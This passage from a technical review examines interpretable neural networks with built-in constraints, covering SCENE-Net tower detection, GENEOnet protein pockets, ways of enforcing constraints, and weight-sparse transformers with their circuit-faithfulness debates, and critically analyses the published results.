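SCENE-Net raises far fewer false alarms, which matters most to the electricity company, but the CNN finds twice as many of the labelled voxels. Part of this difference comes from the chosen thresholds, since a higher threshold generally increases precision and lowers recall. When Lavado and colleagues varied the thresholds, the two networks had similar precision-recall curves, with SCENE-Net's slightly better. This is impressive for so few parameters, but the advantage is smaller than 0.82 against 0.44 suggests.

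The labels are also inaccurate. According to the 2025 paper, about half of the voxels labelled as tower are ground or road, because inspectors mark a generous area around each tower. A perfect detector would therefore have a recall of only about 0.5. If all of SCENE-Net's correct detections lie on real towers, it finds about 26% of the real tower voxels. Some of the CNN's higher recall may come from detecting ground that inspectors mislabelled as tower.

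This comparison shows very little about how much the constraints reduce accuracy, because the CNN differs from SCENE-Net in more than its constraints. The CNN's detectors can take any form, while SCENE-Net's must be cylinders, arrows and spheres, whatever their radii. According to the 2025 paper, the CNN could in principle reproduce SCENE-Net. If so, the CNN's lower precision comes from the way it was trained, overfitting or its threshold, not from a limit on what it can represent.

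### Removing and adding detectors

Lavado and colleagues also trained versions of SCENE-Net with other sets of detectors. A cylinder alone or an arrow alone found nothing. The other versions gave these results, with the implied tower IoU again calculated from precision and recall:

| Detectors | Precision | Recall | Published IoU | Implied tower IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder and sphere | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
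| Arrow and sphere | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| One of each | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| Two of each | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Three of each | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The 2025 paper describes the larger versions as worse and suggests that sharing a fixed total among more detectors dilutes each one. But a network with two detectors of each kind can copy the smaller network by giving the extra detectors a share of 0, so the constraint on the shares can explain the lower precision only if it also makes training harder. The larger versions have a slightly higher implied tower IoU, and the change from the smaller network looks much like the effect of a lower threshold.

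### Noise and the limits of non-expansiveness

The 2025 paper tests SCENE-Net on damaged scans. Deleting half of the laser points at random lowers performance only slightly, from 0.82 to 0.80 in precision and from 0.13 to 0.12 in recall. Moving the points does more harm when the shifts are large. The researchers scaled the coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and added normally distributed noise. With a standard deviation of 0.01, precision is 0.81 and recall is 0.12. At 0.05 they fall to 0.50 and 0.03, and at 0.1 the network finds no towers.

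Non-expansiveness doesn't prevent this because it limits the effect of a change in the voxel values, and a point that moves into a neighbouring voxel can change two of those values by 1, the largest possible amount. On a grid 64 voxels wide, noise of 0.05 moves a typical point by about three voxels along each axis, which destroys the outline of a thin tower. Deleting points does less damage because a voxel keeps its value as long as one point remains in it.

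### Poles beside the road

SemanticKITTI is a public benchmark of laser scans taken from a car. On its pole class, Lavado and colleagues report an IoU of 57.5% for SCENE-Net and 64.8% for RPVNet, a 24.8-million-parameter network that scored highest in their 2023 table. The best of the newer networks added in the 2025 table reaches 69.8% with 2.78 million parameters. Training SCENE-Net on all of the training scans instead of 5% of them changed its score by only about half a percentage point.

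On these figures, a white-box network comes within 7 to 12 percentage points of the best conventional ones. Caution is warranted because the other networks had to label every kind of object, while SCENE-Net only had to separate poles from everything else. Lavado and colleagues also added a loss term that rewards overlap. More seriously, they report no precision or recall for this test. If they calculated IoU by averaging the score for poles with a background score close to 100%, the reported 57.5% would mean about 15% for poles.

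### GENEOnet and the pockets of proteins

GENEOnet detects pockets, the places on a protein where a small molecule such as a drug can bind. Its input is eight maps of the protein, which show properties such as distance or how strongly each region attracts fatty substances. One GENEO processes each map, and the network combines the results using shares. It has 17 trained numbers: eight shape parameters, eight shares and one threshold. Bocchi and colleagues read the shares as the importance of each map. They have better grounds for this than SCENE-Net's designers, because GENEOnet scales each GENEO's output to the range 0 to 1 before combining the outputs. A GENEO can still give mostly low values within that range, so its share is only an approximate measure of the map's importance.

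To check whether the shares depend on the training data, Bocchi and colleagues trained the network 200 times, each time on 200 randomly chosen proteins with their bound molecules. The shares of the distance map and the map of fat-attracting regions stayed well above zero, while those of the gravitational map and the map of water-attracting regions stayed close to zero. Most of the biological networks discussed earlier lacked this kind of repeated training.

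But every run started from the same initial values. The researchers note that the maps of fat-attracting and water-attracting regions often carry much the same information, with opposite signs. When inputs overlap like this, runs with the same starting values can agree even if both maps fit the data almost equally well. Repeating the experiment from random starting values would show whether the agreement depends on the shared start. A share near zero also doesn't show that a property is unrelated to pockets, since another map may already supply the same information.

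The second experiment rotated 2,000 proteins by 90° and compared the top-ranked pocket before and after. Turning a protein doesn't change where a drug binds, so the two predictions should coincide:

| Method | Proteins with at least 95% overlap | Proteins with at least 50% overlap |
|---|---|---|
| GENEOnet | 100% | 100% |
| DeepPocket | 84% | 85% |
| Fpocket | 65% | 66% |
| P2Rank | 0.8% | 79% |

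GENEOnet clearly does best, though a 90° rotation is the easiest case because it maps the voxel grid onto itself. P2Rank's figures suggest that its pockets often shift or change shape slightly rather than move elsewhere. The result supports the equivariant detectors, not the constraint on the shares, because the mixture would be equivariant with any weights.

Bocchi and colleagues report that GENEOnet finds the true pocket slightly more often than other leading methods when each method is limited to one prediction. This counts against the idea that an interpretable network must be less accurate. However, as with SCENE-Net, the competitors are entirely different models, so the comparison can't show how much a constraint itself affects accuracy.

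### Moving back towards black boxes

In *SCENE-Net V2*, the tower researchers (Lavado, Soares and Micheletti, 2024) extend the approach from poles to many kinds of object, but give up some transparency. Their model, which they call a gray-box model, extracts geometric features in a readable way and leaves the classification to a conventional network.

*GIBLy* (Lavado, Micheletti and Soares, 2026) adds a layer of geometric detectors, with about 58,000 parameters, to large existing networks. The largest published gain in mean IoU is 11.5%, on TS40K with Point Transformer V3. A reader can still inspect the shapes that the layer detects, but can't follow how the large network uses them.

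Whether requiring a non-negative radius excludes any functions depends on the detector's formula. With SCENE-Net's $(d^2-r^2)^2$, it excludes none, because radii of −2 and 2 give the same detector. GIBLy's hollow cylinder uses $(d-r)^2$ instead, so a radius of −2 gives a different detector, whose response is weak everywhere because $d+2$ is never zero. The constraint therefore excludes some functions, although probably not useful ones.

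Lavado's doctoral thesis, *Bridging Interpretability and Performance in 3D Deep Learning Through Geometric Inductive Biases*, reports a tower IoU of 72% on TS40K. It concludes that the trade-off between interpretability and performance "need not be steep" when the built-in geometry suits the task. That seems plausible, but it concerns the choice of architecture, because the networks in this line of work differ in size, input and training as well as in their constraints.

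### Comparing ways to enforce the constraints

In *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks*, Lavado and colleagues trained the same networks with a fixed penalty, the augmented Lagrangian method and ADMM. One network, which they call GENEOnet, is a white-box image classifier with about 100,000 parameters, so it can't be the 17-parameter protein model of the same name. They required its parameters to be non-negative, applied an orthogonality constraint and limited the squared weights. The other networks were a small CNN and two larger image classifiers, ResNet13 and VGG11, which had orthogonality constraints and limits on the size of the weights.

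The tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in parentheses:

| Data | Network | Fixed penalty | Augmented Lagrangian | ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CNN | 0.70 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.01) | 0.74 (0.01) |
| MNIST | GENEOnet | 0.80 (0.1) | 0.82 (0.01) | 0.83 (0.02) |
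| CIFAR-10 | CNN | 0.36 (0.01) | 0.44 (0.007) | 0.41 (0.02) |
| CIFAR-10 | GENEOnet | 0.123 (0.01) | 0.128 (0.02) | 0.125 (0.03) |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet13 | 0.71 (0.11) | 0.88 (0.002) | 0.83 (0.006) |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG11 | 0.62 (0.22) | 0.87 (0.002) | 0.86 (0.004) |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet13 | 0.72 (0.02) | 0.77 (0.01) | 0.75 (0.01) |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG11 | 0.72 (0.03) | 0.73 (0.02) | 0.72 (0.01) |

The augmented Lagrangian method has the highest average in seven of the eight rows, ADMM has it in the other, and the fixed penalty has it in none. For the white-box network, the differences are small. On CIFAR-10 its accuracy is between 0.123 and 0.128, while guessing would give 0.10. It has learned almost nothing with any of the three methods, so their order on that dataset is not meaningful.

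The much larger gaps for ResNet13 and VGG11 on CIFAR-10 depend on how Lavado and colleagues calculated the averages. Each figure covers 50 to 100 runs with different settings, including penalty coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1. The fixed penalty's average of 0.62 for VGG11, with a standard deviation of 0.22, would result if half the runs reached 0.84 and the other half 0.40. A researcher who tried several coefficients and kept the best would then get close to the augmented Lagrangian's 0.87. The experiment shows that the fixed penalty is more sensitive to its settings, and so takes longer to tune, but not that a well-chosen penalty gives a worse network.

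The figures for constraint violation are even harder to interpret. GENEOnet's total violation on MNIST was about 2,700 with the fixed penalty, 2,400 with the augmented Lagrangian and 1,700 with ADMM. All three methods kept its parameters non-negative, so all of this violation must come from the other two terms. One of them is a soft constraint, the sum of the squared weights, which no researcher would want to satisfy exactly because it is zero only if every weight is zero.

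The orthogonality and weight-size terms contradict each other. Orthogonality requires each column to have length 1, so the squared weights of a matrix with 50 columns must sum to 50. No network can satisfy both conditions, so the total violation can't reach zero with any training method. Across the eight rows, the augmented Lagrangian has the lowest violation four times, the fixed penalty three times and ADMM once. Reporting non-negativity and orthogonality separately, and leaving out the size of the weights, would have been more useful.

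These experiments can't show how much the constraints reduce accuracy, mainly because they include no unconstrained version of the same network, tuned with equal care. Accuracy on MNIST is low in every row. Conti and colleagues trained an ordinary CNN on shifted MNIST digits and got more than 98% right, compared with 70% to 75% for the CNN here. The constraints may explain much of that gap, but Lavado and colleagues also rotated and inverted their images, which makes the task harder, and averaged their results over poor settings as well as good ones.

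Such a test would take little compute for SCENE-Net, which trains on a laptop in 85 minutes. A researcher could remove the penalty, train all three mixing weights freely and compare the precision of the two versions at equal recall. Since the signs of eight of the network's parameters don't affect the detectors, almost any loss of accuracy would come from constraining the mixing weights and the strength of the sphere.

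## Language models with most weights forced to zero

SCENE-Net's designers decided before training what each of its eleven parameters would represent. Nobody knows how to do that for a language model, whose weights have to capture grammar, facts and much else at once. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers without deciding in advance what each weight would represent. They required nearly every weight to be exactly zero, so that a person could trace the few remaining connections.

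### What a zero guarantees

Each neuron in an ordinary layer with 2,048 inputs has 2,048 incoming weights, too many for a reader to follow even if they know what every input represents. If only five of those weights are non-zero, the reader can list everything the neuron responds to.

The constraint on each weight matrix $W$ is

$$\|W\|_0\le k,$$

where $\|W\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries. It has to be a hard constraint, because only a weight of exactly zero means that there is no connection. But it says nothing about the weights that survive. A surviving weight of 0.7 isn't a share or a radius, and researchers have to work out after training what the neurons at either end of it represent.

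A neuron in a dense model, one whose weights are not forced to zero, often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. This takes many connections, so forcing most weights to zero discourages it. Superposition may also leave stray weights between unrelated concepts. Leo Gao writes in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that forcing weights to zero is a very straightforward way to ensure there are none.

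### Training under a tightening limit

Each training step begins with an update by AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly. The program then keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix, choosing those largest in absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. This is the projection described earlier for this set. The limit also applies to the biases and to the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens.

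Training starts dense, and the limit on non-zero weights usually tightens steadily over the first half of the run. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual tightening helps substantially. One likely reason is that the projection can trap training, as in the earlier example with one permitted weight, so early choices are hard to undo. The researchers suspect that their method tries too few arrangements of connections. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is non-zero at the end of training.

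The researchers also tested a penalty on a smooth estimate of the number of non-zero weights. On a toy language task, it gave a slightly higher loss than the hard limit at every level of sparsity. When the penalty was strong, the model often set all its weights to zero and stopped learning, so they had to stop the penalty from rewarding sparsity beyond a set point.

One part of the model is exempt from the limit, a table with one entry for each pair of tokens, about 4.2 million in all. It adjusts the score of every possible next token based on the current one. Its entries do have a meaning assigned in advance, which is how readily one token follows another. Because the table handles these simple frequencies, the sparse weights don't need to represent them.

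### Finding the circuit for a task

A sparse model may still have millions of connections, too many to read through, so Gao and colleagues look for circuits, which are small sets of connected parts that are enough to perform one task. The parts, or nodes, are neurons, channels inside the attention layers, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the rest of the model. Each non-zero weight between two nodes is an edge.

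The models learned from Python code, and the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations. One is whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Another is whether to close a list with one bracket or two. For each task they prune the model as follows:

1. Give every node a switch. A node that is off always outputs its average value over the training text, so it no longer responds to the input.
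2. Leave the weights alone and train the switches to reduce the task's loss plus a charge for each active node. A switch has no useful slope, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve.
3. Search for the number of nodes at which the loss just reaches 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86% each time.

The settings for this procedure are hard to get right, so the researchers ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task. They measured interpretability by the number of edges in the circuits, averaged over the tasks. As a check, they removed only the circuit from the full model, which made the model far worse at the task.

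A sparse transformer is only partly a white-box network. Its connections can be read directly, but finding the ones that matter for a task requires a separate method.

### How the model closes a quotation

The quotation circuit is the clearest result. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, which each layer reads and adds to. Neurons work on one token at a time, while attention heads move information between tokens. A head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token up to that point. The better a token's key matches the query, the more attention the token gets. The head outputs the average of the tokens' values, weighted by attention.

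In this task the opening mark comes straight after a bracket, as in `print('hello`. The model closes it in two stages:

- In the first layer of neurons, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark, so it detects quotations. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one, so it records the type.
- In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

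For example, suppose the opening mark scores 5 against the query and each of 20 other tokens scores 0. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so the mark gets $e^5/(e^5+20)$, or about 88%, of the attention. If the type is 1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.88 for a double mark and −0.88 for a single one.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, including those 9, so someone might have found the circuit from these connections alone. Other circuits are messier. The six channels in the main account of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and the parts omitted from that account have another 1,217.

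The bracket circuit, however, allowed a stronger test, because researchers could use it to predict how the model would behave on new inputs. One of the circuit's heads averages a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far, and the model treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The full, unpruned model made this mistake, closing the lists with one bracket instead of two, and so did dense models of similar ability. But the researchers studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

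### Capability, interpretability and compute

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary Python text. Gao and colleagues plot such results as a frontier between capability, measured by loss on ordinary text, and interpretability, measured by circuit size. If the total number of weights stays fixed, allowing fewer non-zero weights shrinks the circuits but raises the loss.

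Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved the frontier, giving both a lower loss and smaller circuits. This makes sense because the wider model can compute anything the narrower one can, with the extra weights left at zero, and there are many more ways to place its connections. More training text also lowered the loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

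Since a designer can offset the higher loss by widening the model, much of the constraint's cost takes the form of computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Their appendix gives several reasons:

- Graphics chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second this way and about 60 trillion by other means. Skipping the zeros only becomes faster when fewer than about 1% of the weights are non-zero.
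- Training needs gradients for the zero weights too, since any of them might deserve to return. Adam also stores its running averages for all of them.
- The early part of training is dense or nearly so.

Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues think even purpose-built chips couldn't close the gap, because fetching scattered weights one at a time takes extra wiring. They had trouble going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable. A year later, Barez, Wu and colleagues still list this as a difficulty in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models.

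Limiting how many neurons are active may reduce accuracy less than limiting their connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer be active on any token. The model needed eight times as many neurons as a dense model with a similar loss. Another language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to guess where the neuron would be active. Its guesses were right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 61% for the dense one, while random guessing would give 50%. But each neuron in the sparse model can still have a full set of incoming weights, so the result is about what neurons respond to, not how they are connected.

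### Are the pruned circuits real?

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple English stories. The three tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, choosing "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, and choosing a full stop or a question mark. In both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. In the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

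Drori then found four signs that they misrepresent the models they came from:

- **A nonsense task.** Drori changed the pronoun task so that the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word a probability of around 95%. The real task took about 10 nodes.
- **Missing attention.** In one full model, a head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned version it attends equally to every token, and works only because the values that remain are close to zero everywhere except on names.
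- **Changed roles.** One node in a pruned circuit signals the gender of the first name. In the full model, its value at the end of the sentence doesn't depend on that name.
- **Different behaviour on new sentences.** The two-name examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so "match the first name" and "choose the opposite of the second name" gave the same answers. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Drori pruned it 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits had learned only the second rule and were almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

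Part of the trouble comes from a step that rescales the numbers in each layer to a standard size. When pruning removes most of the nodes, this step amplifies the remaining signals, so a few weak ones can look sufficient. Holding the scale at its original value led to much larger circuits. This change improved behaviour on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened it in another.

Drori blames the four failures on the pruning method, not on sparse training. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set each node to its average. Drori now suspects that averages may be more faithful, although they lead to circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Because of this difference in method, the four failures don't prove that the published Python circuits are wrong. But Gao and colleagues' check, which removed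 the circuit from the full model, can't rule out such failures, since a node may be necessary in the full model and still do a different job there than in the isolated circuit.

In either case, a zero weight between two nodes means there is no direct connection for pruning to find. Pruning can still misidentify which of the existing connections the model relies on.

### Testing weights one at a time

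In a newer test without pruning, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, examine whether a short rule can predict when each weight matters on ordinary text. They set one weight to zero, leave everything else unchanged, and record where the model's predictions change. Given those places, a language model writes up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`".

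To score a rule, they restore the weight only where the rule is true and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\text{increase in loss that remains}}{\text{increase in loss without the weight}}.$$

To test a rule for when a weight matters, researchers remove the weight, then restore it only on tokens where the rule is true, and separately only where it is false. A good rule is true for no more than half of the tokens, and restoring the weight undoes at least 75% of the increase in loss in the first case and at most 25% in the second. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it where the rule is true leaves an increase of 0.0001, that undoes 90% of the increase. A random rule that is true for half of the tokens would fail because restoring the weight would undo about half of the increase in both cases.

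With 100 attempts per weight, some rules will fit the original text by luck. The researchers therefore check the best rule on new text, and then on ten separate samples of it. They call a weight robustly interpretable only if its score is high and stays convincingly above what an uninterpretable weight would get:

| Model | Training text | Robustly interpretable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Gao and colleagues | Python | 15% |
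| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | Large mixed collection | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a higher range for the sparse models, 12 to 31%, which was calculated before the researchers discarded unreliable descriptions. The abstract of the conference version gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, based on a single sample of new text. The stricter count reduces the sparse models' figures by roughly half and the dense models' figures to nearly zero. All these percentages are shares of non-zero weights. Zero weights need no explanation, so a reader can account for a far higher share of all the weights in a sparse model.

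The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative because both were trained on the same text. The exact percentages are less informative because they changed by up to 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

Whether a rule can describe a weight also depends on the form of the rule. One weight in the quotation circuit makes the model less likely to close a string too early. No rule about the current token alone could describe this weight, because the same mark can open or close a string. Once rules could look back eight tokens, one of them scored 0.83, above the threshold of 0.75. Some of the weights that failed may therefore have a simple role that these rules can't express, while others have effects too small to measure.

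Examining individual weights can also show more than examining the neuron they feed. One neuron in the Python model seems to detect numbers, and its nine incoming weights include separate ones for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Matching a weight to a type of number explains when the weight matters but not what it contributes.

Readers can inspect OpenAI's sparse model in an online viewer, which Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* with a warning that it was not yet fully validated.

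### Reaching models that are already dense

The models people use are dense, so a sparse model is more useful if it also helps to explain them. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds with bridges, training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model with the same number of layers. Before each layer, one map converts the dense model's internal values into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also tests hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, and rewards them for matching the dense model's predictions.

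A researcher can then change a readable value in the sparse model and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In one test, the dense model had to close a string that began with a double quotation mark. When the researchers changed the quotation mark type stored in the sparse model from double to single, the dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply. In another test, they made a line beginning with `return` look like one beginning with `while`, and the dense model became more likely to add a colon, though the effect was weaker. These two hand-picked examples from one four-layer model show that the bridge can transfer a concept between the models, but the dense model may still compute its answer differently from the sparse one.

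Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share common patterns, which would make sparse ones useful even without bridges. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found little sign of this. They trained dense and sparse transformers to choose the next step of simple logical proofs, then compared the ten most important groups of connections in a dense model and in one with 75% of its weights set to zero. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.16, about what chance would give. The overlap between the most important attention heads was initially much higher, at 0.67, but many heads had tied scores and the program had picked the ones listed first. Breaking ties at random reduced this overlap to 0.03.

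Low overlap between heads is unsurprising because heads are numbered arbitrarily in separately trained networks. Comparing groups of connections is fairer, since Sheng and Fu defined the groups by layer and component type. Even so, two models could use the same method with different parts.

Another approach starts from the dense model's weights. Yan, Huang and colleagues approximate each matrix as a product of two sparse ones, $W\approx AB$, which they find with ADMM (*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, 2026). Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. They replaced all 48 attention and neuron matrices in GPT-2 Small with these products, then retrained the non-zero values. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start with the same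 number of non-zero weights.

The decomposition used 21 million tokens and the sparse training 2.9 billion, although the smaller figure excludes GPT-2's original training text. Yan and colleagues also extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of them, removing the circuit from the sparsely trained model did almost no harm, so those circuits weren't necessary. The decomposed model's circuits were necessary for all four tasks. But both models had only about 68% zeros, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, so the comparison doesn't show how circuits in those models would have done.
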